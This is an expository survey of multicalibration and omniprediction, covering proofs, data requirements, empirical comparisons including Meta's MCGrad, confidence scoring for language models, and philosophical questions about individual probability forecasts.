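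We still need to find an r whose average prediction is wrong. Let a be the average distance between p and p*. Predictions that are too high and predictions that are too low together account for this distance, so one of the two kinds must contribute at least a/2. Let r equal p on predictions of that kind and p* everywhere else. Then r lies between p and p*, and its errors all have the same sign, so they can't cancel. Its average prediction is therefore off by at least a/2.

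The example with 20 yes-or-no features, where the outcome is 1 for patients with an odd number of them, shows how large this error can be. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated on the groups defined by four features, so it is an omnipredictor, but every prediction is 1/2 away from the truth. Now suppose r predicts 1 for patients with an odd number of features and 1/2 for the rest. Its average prediction is 0.75, but only half of the patients have the outcome. Both hospitals still treat everyone, as they would with the constant prediction. A third hospital with a threshold of 0.6 would now treat exactly the patients who have the outcome, instead of treating no one.

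These decisions meet the guarantee, but r predicts their consequences badly. It predicts that a quarter of the second hospital's treatments will be needless, for an average loss of 0.0875, but half are needless and the loss is 0.175. r lacks the property that *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls "no surprises", which means that when a user acts on a calibrated predictor, the actual average loss equals the loss that the predictions imply. A hospital needs this property if it also uses the score to plan its budget or the number of beds.

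Computing r takes about as much work as computing the outcome itself, so r is useful mainly for proving that the definitions differ. The general theorem requires only a yes-or-no function that no function in C can predict noticeably better than chance. A counting argument shows that such a function exists whenever those in C have short descriptions. If r must also be efficient to compute, the proof relies on plausible but unproven assumptions from complexity theory.

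The proof with simulated outcomes establishes loss outcome indistinguishability, which is stronger than omniprediction. This property requires that, for every loss in the family and every c in C, the loss of c minus the loss of acting on p be nearly the same for real and simulated outcomes. The difference is never negative under simulated outcomes, so it is at most slightly negative under real ones, which implies omniprediction. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that loss outcome indistinguishability does require a form of calibrated multiaccuracy.

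The proof uses a neutral action, whose loss is the same whatever the outcome. For squared error, predicting 1/2 is neutral because its loss is always 1/4. Suppose C includes the rule that always takes the neutral action. That rule has the same loss under real and simulated outcomes, so loss outcome indistinguishability with error α implies that the loss of acting on p differs by at most α between the two, which is a form of calibration. The loss of any other rule c in C can then differ by at most 2α between real and simulated outcomes, which is multiaccuracy on the functions Δ(c(X)).

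The second hospital's loss has no neutral action, because the loss depends on the outcome whether or not the hospital treats the patient. But we can add 0.35 to the loss for every patient who develops sepsis. This doesn't change any decision, because the added amount is the same for both actions. Treatment then has a loss of 0.35 for every patient, so it is neutral, and leaving a sepsis patient untreated has a loss of 1.

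Casacuberta and colleagues suggest that algorithms designed to achieve loss outcome indistinguishability may do more work than omniprediction requires. Their result means that there are more omnipredictors than predictors that satisfy loss outcome indistinguishability, though it doesn't include a faster algorithm.

### How much data many decisions need

Serving every loss at once takes hardly more data than serving one. Gibbs and Tibshirani note that learning a single yes-or-no classifier almost as accurate as the best in C takes about d/ε² examples, where d is the VC dimension of C. Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim showed in 2025 that omniprediction needs no more than this, up to logarithmic factors, if d instead measures the complexity of the functions Δ(c(X)). Multicalibration takes about 1/ε³ examples.

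The saving is possible because these decisions depend only on whether a prediction is above a threshold. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 0.35 needs only the total error on each side of that threshold to be small, so the less strict measure of calibration, which uses cutoffs, can replace the expected calibration error (ECE).

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Its second column uses d = 100 and ε = 0.1.

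| Method | Examples needed | With d = 100 and ε = 0.1 | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2022 | d/ε⁴ + ε⁻¹⁰ | 10 billion | Deterministic |
| Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025 | d/ε² | 10,000 | Randomized |
| Gibbs and Tibshirani | d/ε² | 10,000 | Deterministic, for proper losses |
| Noarov and Roth, 2026 | d/ε² | 10,000 | Deterministic, for broader families of losses |

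Gibbs and Tibshirani reduce the problem to combining a finite set of predictors to do well on a small collection of threshold decisions. In their experiments on simulated data and a sales forecasting dataset, this method had errors similar to those of the randomized methods, while boosting methods that aim for multicalibration or calibrated multiaccuracy did worse. Noarov and Roth obtain their result with the same confidence-interval technique that removes the randomness from multicalibrated predictors.

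### Adjusting a score that already exists

A hospital that cannot retrain a risk score it has bought can still adjust its outputs, so the competing rules are functions of the score alone. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues measure the score's shortcomings by the largest improvement that any such adjustment could bring on any proper loss. Up to constants, this quantity lies between the squared ECE and the ECE. If every adjustment is allowed, no finite sample is enough to estimate it. Surprisingly, this holds even if the adjusted score can change no faster than the original.

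The estimate becomes feasible if the adjustments must preserve the order of the scores. The pool adjacent violators algorithm is a standard way to find such an adjustment. It merges neighboring scores whenever their average outcomes are in the wrong order. Suppose equal numbers of patients have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and their rates of sepsis are 30, 20 and 70 percent. The algorithm merges the first two groups and gives them a score of 0.25, and it raises the third group's score to 0.7. The second hospital no longer treats the patients who had scored 0.4, so its loss falls from 0.193 to 0.143. The first hospital still treats everyone, so its loss stays at 0.12.

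Gopalan and colleagues prove that this one adjustment competes with the best order-preserving adjustment for every proper loss at once. They give a similar guarantee for a method that sorts patients into bins of equal size and replaces each score with the average outcome in its bin. Practitioners had used both methods for years without a guarantee that covered so many decisions.

### More than two outcomes

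The hospital may want to distinguish patients who will recover on the ward, need intensive care or die. A prediction is then a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. The proof with simulated outcomes still works, and *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* states the calibration and multiaccuracy steps in this general form. But the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of outcomes, because calibration has to hold for every combination of probabilities.

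Hu, Tian and Yang (2026), in *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction*, give an algorithm that needs about ε^−(k+1) examples for k possible outcomes, regardless of the number of features. It competes with all linear rules of bounded size on the losses of generalized linear models. The best earlier general bound was about ε^−(4k+2) and covered only finite classes of rules. With four outcomes and ε = 0.1, the new bound is about 100,000 examples and the old one about 10¹⁸, ignoring constants and factors of k.

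The algorithm treats calibration and multiaccuracy as two targets in a repeated game. Blackwell's approachability theorem, from 1956, describes when a player can steer the long-run average of a list of payoffs into a chosen set. Hu and colleagues show that a player can sometimes reach either of two such sets but not both at once. They therefore require a single forecast that works for any weighted average of the two goals. The minimax theorem guarantees that this forecast exists because calibration and multiaccuracy errors are linear in the difference between the forecast and the outcome.

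For two outcomes, the general bound would be ε⁻³, which is worse than the ε⁻² possible with threshold decisions. Hu and colleagues show that the natural extension of this shortcut to three or more outcomes fails. Any method that relies on full calibration and multiaccuracy needs resources that grow exponentially with k. Since omniprediction requires neither condition, a different method might avoid this growth.

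### Where the guarantee stops

The developer doesn't need to know the loss in advance, but the user has to know it when choosing an action. An omnipredictor gives the right threshold whether the loss for needless treatment is 0.2 or 0.35, but the hospital can't use it to determine which value is correct.

The loss may also vary between patients, for example if older people tolerate the treatment less well. The overall guarantee doesn't cover a separate loss for each age group, because a predictor can do well on average and badly for one group. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan and colleagues solve this with a richer class of auditors. For example, a predictor that is multicalibrated on decision trees of depth five can compete with every depth-three tree within every group that a depth-two tree can define. Like multicalibration itself, this guarantee is weak for small groups. This kind of guarantee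 is known as panprediction, and Noarov and Roth also give a deterministic predictor that achieves it at the best possible rate.

All these results depend on limiting the comparison class C. If C contained every possible rule, an omnipredictor would have to do about as well as p* itself. Gibbs and Tibshirani prove that the worst shortfall over proper losses would then be at least 1/210 of the square of the average distance between p and p*, and at most twice the average distance. So omniprediction would be about as hard as estimating p*. If p* can be any function of ten measurements that doesn't change too fast, getting the average error down to 0.1 can take on the order of 10¹² examples, ignoring constants. With a smaller class, an omnipredictor can still lead to poor decisions, because every rule in C may be poor.

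Finally, the proof compares actions as if they didn't change the outcome. This is reasonable for carrying an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain. But early treatment may prevent sepsis, so a treated patient who stays well might otherwise have fallen ill. If the hospital retrains its score on such records, the score may rate similar patients as low risk, and the hospital may stop treating them. Gopalan and colleagues cite Kim and Perdomo's extension of loss outcome indistinguishability to "performative" prediction, where the forecasts influence the outcomes. The predictor then has to model how the outcome depends on the decision as well as on the patient's features.

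## Does multicalibration make a difference on real data?

Multicalibration has little to offer if ordinary training already leaves few violations to correct, as the theorem on large neural networks suggests it might. Early applications couldn't settle this because they covered only one or two datasets each. In 2019, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou applied multiaccuracy to face classification and income prediction. In 2021, Barda and colleagues recalibrated medical risk scores for many subpopulations in Israeli health records. The first systematic test came from Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*

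### The largest comparison

Hansen and colleagues used nine datasets. Five are tables with between 11,000 and 196,000 records each: incomes in California (ACS Income), credit card defaults in Taiwan, mortgage applications in Texas (HMDA), a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, and medical visits by US households (MEPS). Two larger datasets contain text and two contain images. For each dataset, the researchers defined roughly 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as Black women or married people over 60, each containing at least 0.5 percent of the records.

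They trained six kinds of model on the tables, from naive Bayes (a simple method that treats features as independent) to small neural networks. For the text and images, they used much larger networks. They then tried two kinds of multicalibration algorithm, the 2017 correction algorithm and a family of methods by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao. Those methods work like a repeated game in which one player adjusts the predictions and the other looks for groups for which the predictions are wrong. For comparison, they tried ordinary recalibration methods that ignore groups, such as isotonic regression, which finds the best order-preserving adjustment of the predictions. They ran the multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times.

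The table gives some of their results. The first number is a smoothed ECE within the worst group, and the percentage is the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions with a cutoff of 1/2. The two multicalibration algorithms use the settings that had the lowest worst-group error on separate validation data.

| Dataset and model | Ordinary training | 2017 algorithm | Game-based algorithms | Isotonic regression |
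|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, neural network | 0.086 (86.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.076 (86.4%) | 0.089 (86.4%) |
| MEPS, naive Bayes | 0.287 (71.4%) | 0.104 (83.5%) | 0.155 (82.8%) | 0.122 (83.1%) |
| ACS Income, neural network | 0.058 (81.2%) | 0.063 (61.5%) | 0.055 (81.0%) | 0.057 (81.1%) |
| ACS Income, logistic regression | 0.063 (77.9%) | 0.037 (78.3%) | 0.057 (78.3%) | 0.066 (77.5%) |
| HMDA, logistic regression | 0.101 (82.7%) | 0.040 (83.0%) | 0.076 (83.3%) | 0.087 (83.2%) |
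| Online comments, DistilBERT | 0.060 (91.5%) | 0.043 (91.5%) | 0.043 (91.5%) | 0.032 (91.6%) |
| Product reviews, ResNet-56 | 0.094 (86.7%) | 0.047 (84.8%) | 0.081 (86.3%) | 0.078 (86.3%) |

For neural networks on tabular data, the best multicalibration algorithm improved only slightly on ordinary training. It lowered the worst-group error by about 0.01 or less on four of the five datasets, and by about 0.03 on HMDA. Naive Bayes started out badly calibrated and improved a great deal, but most of that improvement came from isotonic regression. Hansen and colleagues conclude that models that are calibrated overall on tabular data tend to be multicalibrated as well. They repeated the tabular experiments with a second set of groups and reached the same conclusion.

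Logistic regression is a partial exception. On ACS Income and HMDA, the 2017 algorithm cut the logistic regression's worst-group error by roughly 40 and 60 percent without reducing accuracy, while isotonic regression did little to reduce it. This fits the theory, because a logistic regression can represent few corrections that depend on both group and prediction.

The large networks also benefited more often. The 2017 algorithm lowered the worst-group error in five of six experiments on text and images. The largest drop, from about 0.07 to 0.02, was for a network that detects tumors in images of lymph node tissue. But isotonic regression also helped in four of the six, and it did better than either multicalibration algorithm on online comments.

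### What the worst-group error can hide

On ACS Income, the 2017 algorithm reduced the neural network's accuracy from 81.2 to 61.5 percent. About 59 percent of people in that dataset earn $50,000 or less, so predicting this for everyone would be almost as accurate. The worst-group error barely reflects this loss of accuracy.

The full results suggest an explanation. On MEPS, credit card defaults and marketing calls, the 2017 algorithm has exactly the same results for all six kinds of model. We would expect this if the selected settings used all the training data for post-processing, because in that case Hansen and colleagues started the algorithm from a prediction of 1/2 for everyone, and the original model played no part. With so few groups, the algorithm can then build only a coarse predictor, which may still be well calibrated on every group. Choosing settings by worst-group calibration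 alone can therefore discard most of what a model has learned.

Even with better settings, holding out data for post-processing leaves less for training. For neural networks on HMDA, the worst-group error was lowest when the researchers held out 40 percent of the training data. Holding out 10 percent gave the highest accuracy, about 2 percentage points more than holding out 40 percent. Using the same data for training and post-processing avoids this tradeoff, and for most models on HMDA it worked about as well as holding data out. On credit card defaults, however, it raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1.

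Many of the differences are also small compared with the noise. In the credit card data, only 225 people are married and over 60, and about 45 of them are in the test set. The group's true default rate is about 27 percent, but the rate in a random sample of 45 would typically be off by 6 or 7 percentage points, which is as large as the errors in much of the table. Hansen and colleagues averaged their results over several splits of the data into training and validation sets, but they used the same test set each time, so averaging doesn't remove this noise.

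The result can also depend on the choice of measure. For decision trees on MEPS, the game-based algorithms lowered the worst group's ordinary ECE from 0.261 to 0.156, but lowered the smoothed version only from 0.166 to 0.155, which is within the margin of error. The two measures nearly agreed on datasets with more than 100,000 records, with some exceptions, such as models that output only 0 or 1.

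Preetum Nakkiran, who co-wrote the study, also helped prove the theorem that large networks are usually multicalibrated and helped develop the smoothed ECE. The code is public. The results for large networks and logistic regression show that ordinary training isn't always enough for multicalibration.

### A more favorable result from Meta

Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, dispute two of these findings: that isotonic regression is often competitive, and that multicalibration may reduce accuracy. They tested MCGrad, their method based on gradient-boosted trees, on 11 public datasets. To measure miscalibration, they find the range of predictions where a group's total outcome differs most from its total prediction, then divide this difference by the amount that chance would typically produce. The score for the worst group reflects the strength of the evidence for miscalibration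 rather than the size of the error, so the same error scores about twice as high with four times as much data.

| Method | Average reduction on groups listed in advance | Average reduction on a large generated set of groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 54% | 56.1% |
| One round of small trees (Jin and colleagues) | 51% | 11.9% |
| 2017 algorithm | 36% | 1.4% |
| Isotonic regression | 16% | 9.6% |

The second and third methods receive the list of fewer than 15 groups, and they do much better on those groups than on the others. This is the clearest evidence that results for a few fixed groups don't reliably predict results for the much larger classes in the theory. MCGrad receives only the features and does about equally well on both sets of groups.

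The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tax and colleagues started from logistic regression on every dataset, and Hansen and colleagues also found clear gains for that model. MCGrad's trees can use any available feature, so they also add a more flexible model on top of a linear one, which probably explains part of the improvement in accuracy.

Meta's production data provide a harder test. On one platform, Tax and colleagues applied MCGrad to 27 models that already used boosted trees and Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to a model's scores. In randomized comparisons on live traffic, the MCGrad version did significantly better for 24 of the models, and Meta adopted it for those. On a second platform with 120 models, MCGrad lowered the log loss (a proper loss that heavily penalizes confident mistakes) for 88.7 percent of them. Across all 120, the median reduction in log loss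 was 1.4 percent, and the median ECE fell by 54 percent.

Some of these gains may not require multicalibration. The baseline models on the second platform were uncalibrated, and ordinary recalibration might also have lowered their ECE considerably. In a later period with 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26 percent for a tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets from different populations. The production results don't include errors for separate groups, so they show that the method improves predictions overall but not which groups it helps.

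Tax and colleagues also explain why companies had rarely used multicalibration. Engineers had trouble deciding which groups to protect, didn't want to tune another algorithm, and wouldn't accept any loss of accuracy. Tuning was a real obstacle, since the best game-based method in Hansen and colleagues' study used at least 15 different settings across 30 combinations of table and model. Meta's team instead chose one set of defaults by testing on 35 internal datasets. MCGrad is also faster than the 2017 algorithm, taking about 20 microseconds per prediction with 1,000 groups instead of about 5,000.

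Hansen and colleagues recommend that a team with a short list of groups first try isotonic regression, which is fast and needs no tuning, and then check whether the worst group's error is acceptable.

### How confident should a language model be?

Developers of language models may want to show users the probability that an answer is correct. In *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024) tested multicalibration for this purpose on six sets of questions with four models, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. They computed a starting score by prompting a model to judge whether an answer was true and comparing the probabilities it gave to "True" and "False". The questions didn't come with ready-made groups, so the researchers formed groups by either clustering similar questions or having a model answer yes-or-no questions about each one,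 such as whether it involved mathematics.

On MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects, the starting score had a squared error of 0.305. Rescaling without groups lowered it to 0.228, and multicalibration lowered it to 0.225. On all six question sets, rescaling achieved about 95 percent or more of the best reduction. A version of the 2017 algorithm had an error of 0.252 on MMLU and did worse than rescaling because it overfitted. Detommaso and colleagues improved it by correcting larger sets of predictions at once, such as all those below a cutoff, and by stopping when the error on held-out data no longer fell.

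Using groups made more difference to errors within individual subjects. For security questions, the root-mean-square gap between confidence and accuracy fell from about 39 percentage points to 19 with rescaling and 15 with multicalibration. But for religion, a method that ignored groups reduced the gap to 18 points, compared with 25 for multicalibration.

Topics may not be the most useful groups. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In one test, a predictor multicalibrated on topics rated a set of answers to computer security questions 70 to 80 percent likely to be correct. Its average confidence in these answers was 76.1 percent and 74.7 percent of them were correct, so it seemed well calibrated. But when the reasoning included several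 plausible answers, only 50 percent were correct, compared with 90.6 percent of the rest.

With these extra groups, the squared error on four question sets was 4.5 to 15 percent lower than with topics alone, and calibration within topics stayed about the same. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The written reasoning only has to be statistically related to the predictor's errors; it doesn't have to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. Fedorova and colleagues prove that extra groups can lower the squared error only if they reveal something about these errors that the existing groups miss.

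### Using a predictor on a new population

A hospital may want to use a risk score from a region with a different mix of patients. Suppose the true probability p*(x) for each kind of patient is the same in both places, and only the numbers of each kind differ. This is called covariate shift. Let w(x) be how common patients with features x are in the new population divided by how common they are in the old one. Then

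$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[Y-p(X)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[w(X)\,(Y-p(X))].$$

The right side is a multiaccuracy error with w as the test. If w never exceeds B, and p has a multiaccuracy error of at most ε on w/B, the average prediction in the new population is off by at most Bε.

For example, suppose 20 percent of patients in the old region are over 65, compared with 40 percent in the new one. The ratio w is then 2 for older patients and 0.75 for the others. A score that is 8 percentage points too low for older patients and 2 points too high for everyone else is right on average in the old region. In the new region it is, on average, 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 2 = 2 points too low. Correcting the average error in each age group would have prevented this.

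The usual approach is to estimate w for each new population and reweight the old data. A multiaccurate predictor needs no such estimate, and it works for every population whose w is in the class. Kim and colleagues called this "universal adaptability" in 2022 and tested it with two US health surveys, NHANES and NHIS. Ye and Li extend the theory to predictors that stay multicalibrated in the new population and to learning from several old populations. They stress that the benefit depends on how well the class can represent w. If p* changes, for example because treatment has improved, the equation no longer holds, and Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad can then make predictions worse.

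### Correcting predictions without clean labels

Post-processing normally requires a known outcome for every person in the sample. A hospital may instead have a list of confirmed cases of a disease and a much larger set of patients who may or may not have it. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, show that this can be enough. Let π be the share of the population with the disease, and let h(p) be a weight that depends on the prediction. Then

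$$\mathbb{E}[c(X)h(p(X))(Y-p(X))]=\pi\,\mathbb{E}[c(X)h(p(X))\mid Y=1]-\mathbb{E}[c(X)h(p(X))p(X)].$$

The confirmed cases provide the first average on the right, and the unlabeled patients provide the second.

Suppose 20 percent of patients have the disease. Older women with a predicted risk of 0.4 make up 30 percent of the confirmed cases and 12 percent of all patients. Sick patients in this group are therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent of all patients, but the predictions put them at 0.12 × 0.4 = 4.8 percent. The group's true risk is 50 percent, not 40. If only 16 percent of patients had the disease, the same data would show no error, so the method requires knowing π, the share of patients with the disease. It also requires the confirmed cases to be representative of all cases, which they may not be if doctors test some groups more often than others.

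Futami and Ishida derived similar formulas for two other kinds of data: two unlabeled samples that contain the outcome in different, known proportions, and positive cases only, each with a known probability of being positive. They tested all three formulas on four of the tables used by Hansen and colleagues, hiding the real labels. The estimates for the first two kinds of data mostly agreed with the errors calculated from the real labels. The estimates from positive cases only were less reliable, probably because the probabilities came from another model and contained errors.

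Corrections based on these estimates often improved predictors, especially those trained without clean labels, which started out less well calibrated. Platt scaling, adapted to the same kinds of data, was again a strong competitor. Because the researchers created the incomplete data from fully labeled datasets, they knew how the labels had been hidden. A hospital would have to estimate this and need some clean labels to check the estimate.

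### Better calibration and better decisions

A lower calibration error doesn't necessarily change what anyone does. For the network that detects toxic comments, the 2017 algorithm lowered the worst group's ECE from 0.065 to 0.047, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.032. Under the guarantee for decisions based on calibrated predictions, the most a moderator could lose in that group by trusting the score falls from 0.13 to 0.094 or 0.064, if payoffs range from 0 to 1. The actual loss may be much smaller. With a cutoff of 1/2, accuracy on all comments changed by at most about 0.1 percentage points. On product reviews, the 2017 algorithm halved the worst group's calibration error but made the yes-or-no predictions less accurate.

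Accuracy at a cutoff of 1/2 measures only decisions in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Corrections that leave this accuracy unchanged could still improve or worsen decisions at the two hospitals with cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.35. To measure this effect, we would have to calculate each group's loss at each hospital's cutoff.

Meta's live comparisons come closer to measuring the effect on decisions. MCGrad improved the area under the precision-recall curve for 24 of the 27 models. This area is higher when a model ranks the actual positives nearer the top. Platt scaling normally can't produce this gain because it keeps predictions in the same order, whereas multicalibration can reorder them.

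## What do the proofs show about forecasts, individuals and knowledge?

Some of the people who developed this theory draw conclusions from its proofs about what a forecast can be evidence of and what it means to give one person a probability. These conclusions don't depend on how much the algorithms help in practice.

### A complaint that contains its own remedy

If someone shows that a predictor is wrong on average about a large group, the same evidence can be used to correct it. Adding the average gap between outcomes and predictions to the group's predictions lowers the squared error, which is why the 2017 algorithm must eventually stop. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) concludes that this makes predictions about people open to challenge.

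A "contestable" model comes with a fixed set of data for settling disputes. Anyone may challenge the model by submitting a group. If the group is too small, or its average prediction is already close to its average outcome, the challenge fails. Otherwise the model has to change, and it becomes more accurate. The number of challenges the data can settle grows exponentially with the size of the dataset, because only successful challenges change the model, and each lowers the squared error enough that there can't be many before it would reach zero.

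Other complaints about fairness don't work this way. Unequal false positive rates, for example, don't show that a more accurate score is possible, because even the true probabilities, p*, can produce them. And someone still has to find the group that the model gets wrong, which is as hard as learning when the class of groups is rich.

### A simple forecast of a complicated world

The regularity lemma shows that a forecast can also pass every test in a class while being far simpler than the truth. Roth and colleagues see this as a limit on what we can learn from outcomes. In one world, every day has a 1/2 chance of rain. In a second, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time. A single number describes the first world, while describing the second takes an entry for every day. But if the date is the only feature, no record of the weather can distinguish them.

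Forecasting 1/2 is also the best anyone could do in the second world. A theorem Dawid proved in 1985 implies that any two computable forecasts that are calibrated on every computable selection of days must eventually almost agree. In the second world, such forecasts must approach 1/2, because God's own list is too random for any program to produce.

Perdomo and Recht make a related point about defensive forecasting, which chooses each forecast to offset past errors. Judged afterwards by the chosen tests, the outcomes look like flips of coins with the announced probabilities. But the probabilities are a form of bookkeeping, and the outcomes need not have been random.

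### Passing a test without knowing anything

Recht concludes from this that neither calibration nor a good score on a proper loss shows that a forecaster has a "world model". He argues that someone can predict a system without understanding it, although understanding it should make prediction possible, at least for a while. Successful forecasters advise finding similar past events, calculating how often the outcome occurred, adjusting for new information and checking that the record stays calibrated. None of this takes expert knowledge of the subject, and a program could do it. Defensive forecasting does it with a guarantee, provided that the forecaster knows the tests in advance.

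The problem extends beyond calibration. In *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, Sandroni (2003) considers any test that takes a sequence of forecasts and outcomes and returns "pass" or "fail", provided it does not reject a forecaster who announces the true conditional probabilities. Sandroni proves that someone who knows nothing about the process can produce forecasts that pass the test on every sequence of outcomes.

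An honest forecaster who knows the process can pass the test. As in Hart's proof for calibration, a minimax theorem then implies that a single randomized strategy can pass it against every process. So if the test passes an honest forecaster 95 percent of the time, a forecaster who doesn't know the process can also pass about 95 percent of the time, whatever happens. Shmaya proved a similar result for infinite sequences of forecasts, under a mild technical condition on the test.

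Some tests can't be passed by an ignorant forecaster, but they need more than the record of past forecasts and outcomes. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, show that such tests must use what the forecaster would predict given data nobody has seen yet. For example, an examiner might ask today what the forecaster will say on Friday if it rains on Thursday, and what the forecaster will say if it doesn't. The forecaster then has to reveal part of a theory instead of giving one number at a time.

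### When a good record is evidence

Recht's argument is strongest when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. Suppose instead that the forecaster must submit a finished predictor before an examiner checks it against the outcomes of 500 patients drawn at random from a population. The forecaster then can't correct errors along the way. Someone with no information about the population wouldn't even know the average outcome, so passing the check is evidence that the forecaster has some information about it.

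Höltgen (2026) uses a counting argument in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* to show how strong this evidence is. If a predictor's average error over the whole population is 0.2, at most about 0.4 percent of possible samples of 500 would show an average error below 0.05. But the information could come entirely from old records, since a defensive forecaster, like other online algorithms, can be turned into a batch predictor. Perdomo and Recht add that the guarantees for arbitrary sequences don't establish whether the future will resemble the past, which is a separate assumption.

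Tests chosen afterwards are also harder to pass. A defensive forecaster's guarantee covers only the tests on its list. If the list checks only the overall average, a forecast of 0.5 for everyone can pass even though 70 percent of patients with a high level of some blood marker fall ill. An auditor who thinks of that group a year later will find the error, and the test is fair if the auditor chose the group without looking at the outcomes.

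The auditor needs a test that the forecaster didn't prepare for, and keeping the test secret doesn't guarantee that. If the auditor draws it at random from a list that the forecaster knows, Sandroni's argument still applies to the average chance of passing.

Comparing forecasters reveals more than testing one alone. Roth and colleagues cite two 2008 papers, by Al-Najjar and Weinstein and by Feinberg and Stewart, that give tests for telling a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who doesn't. Feinberg and Stewart check the outcomes separately for each combination of forecasts. If one forecaster often says 0.3 when the other says 0.6, we can tell from the outcomes on those occasions that at least one of them is wrong.

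Squared error can also distinguish between two calibrated forecasters. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, imagines a forecaster with a crystal ball who predicts rain with certainty and is right every day, so her squared error is zero. If rain looks like fair coin flips to everyone else, no forecaster who works from past records can expect to match her.

Recht includes proper losses, such as squared error, among the measures that forecasters can game. But the supporting theorem is weaker for proper losses than for calibration. Perdomo and Recht prove that a defensive forecaster can do nearly as well as the best linear rule chosen in hindsight. They stress that such forecasts are only as good as this baseline, so if every linear rule predicts badly, the defensive forecaster may too. Consistently beating well-informed rivals is therefore evidence that a forecaster has information they lack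 or uses the same information better. Recht is still right that this success doesn't prove understanding, because a forecaster could achieve it by using a correlation that nobody can explain.

### Which group does one person belong to?

A long record of forecasts doesn't settle what the probability given for one person means. Dawid asks how likely a man called Sam is to die in the next 12 months. Sam belongs to many groups with different death rates, and choosing among them is called the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who described the problem in 1949, proposed using the narrowest class with adequate statistics, as summarized in *Computing Reference Classes* (2013).

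The rule can fail to give an answer. Suppose Sam smokes and runs marathons. Among men of his age, 3 percent of smokers and 0.5 percent of marathon runners die within a year, and the records contain only two men who do both. Neither of the two large groups contains the other, so neither is narrower in Reichenbach's sense.

Adding more detail about Sam doesn't help, because fewer people match a fuller description, until only Sam is left. Dawid calls the number that might emerge from a complete description the "deep" risk, and sees little reason to think that the frequencies settle on such a number. With enough detail about a coin toss, the probability of heads might become 0 or 1.

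With multicalibration, a predictor can be right on average for smokers and for runners at once, so nobody has to choose between the two groups. But many predictors meet this requirement, and they can give Sam different numbers.

Dawid also tries starting from individuals. He fixes the information that forecasters may use and requires their forecasts to be calibrated on every subset of people that this information can pick out. The forecasts of any two forecasters who meet this requirement must converge as the sequence of people grows. Group frequencies still don't determine Sam's risk, because the forecasters could change their numbers for any finite set of people and still meet the requirement. There is also no general method for producing such forecasts.

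Even in the limit, the risks depend on the information, just as p* depends on which features the hospital records. Dawid concludes that objective individual risks don't exist. But if someone's forecasts have passed suitable tests in large numbers, we have some reason to trust their forecast for Sam.

Höltgen agrees that there are no true probabilities to find, but argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On this view, every probability comes from a method, which consists of a choice of what to record about a case and a rule that turns the record into a number. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so users should pick one that is calibrated on the cases they care about. For example, doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 percent risk of breast cancer, presumably because of the rate among women with the same gene mutation.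 On Höltgen's view, that number was her risk, but only relative to the doctors' method.

This answer works well for an insurer with thousands of policies. It is less helpful to a patient deciding once whether to have surgery, and Höltgen concedes that we can't count on calibration over a handful of serious decisions.

### Two hospitals and one patient

Suppose the groups in C are women, men and the whole population. Among both women and men, half carry a gene variant, and a disease develops in 70 percent of carriers and 30 percent of non-carriers. One hospital predicts a 50 percent risk for everyone. Another tests for the variant and predicts 70 percent for carriers and 30 percent for non-carriers. Both predictors are perfectly multicalibrated on C, but their predictions differ for every patient. The first hospital gives Anna, a carrier, a risk of 50 percent, and the second gives her 70 percent.

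The disagreement defines a useful new group, the patients to whom the second hospital gives the higher number. These patients are the carriers, and their average outcome is 0.7, so the first hospital's predictions for them are too low.

Roth and colleagues turn this into a procedure called Reconcile, which works for any two predictors. Suppose the predictors differ by more than ε on at least a fraction α of the population.

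1. Split the people on whom they differ into those for whom the first prediction is higher and those for whom the second is higher. At least one of these groups has a share of α/2 or more.
2. In that group, the two average predictions are more than ε apart, so the average outcome is at least ε/2 away from one of them.
3. Add the gap to that predictor's values in the group. This lowers its squared error by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8.
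4. Repeat until the predictors differ by more than ε on less than a share α of the population.

If several corrections are possible, the procedure picks the one that lowers the squared error most. It also rounds the corrections, which at most halves the guaranteed improvement. The number of rounds is therefore at most 16/(αε²) times the sum of the two initial squared errors.

In the next example, gene variants G and H each occur in half of patients, independently of each other, so each row of the table covers a quarter of the population. One predictor uses only G, and the other uses only H.

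| Variants | Average outcome | Predictor using G | Predictor using H | Both after Reconcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Only G | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Only H | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

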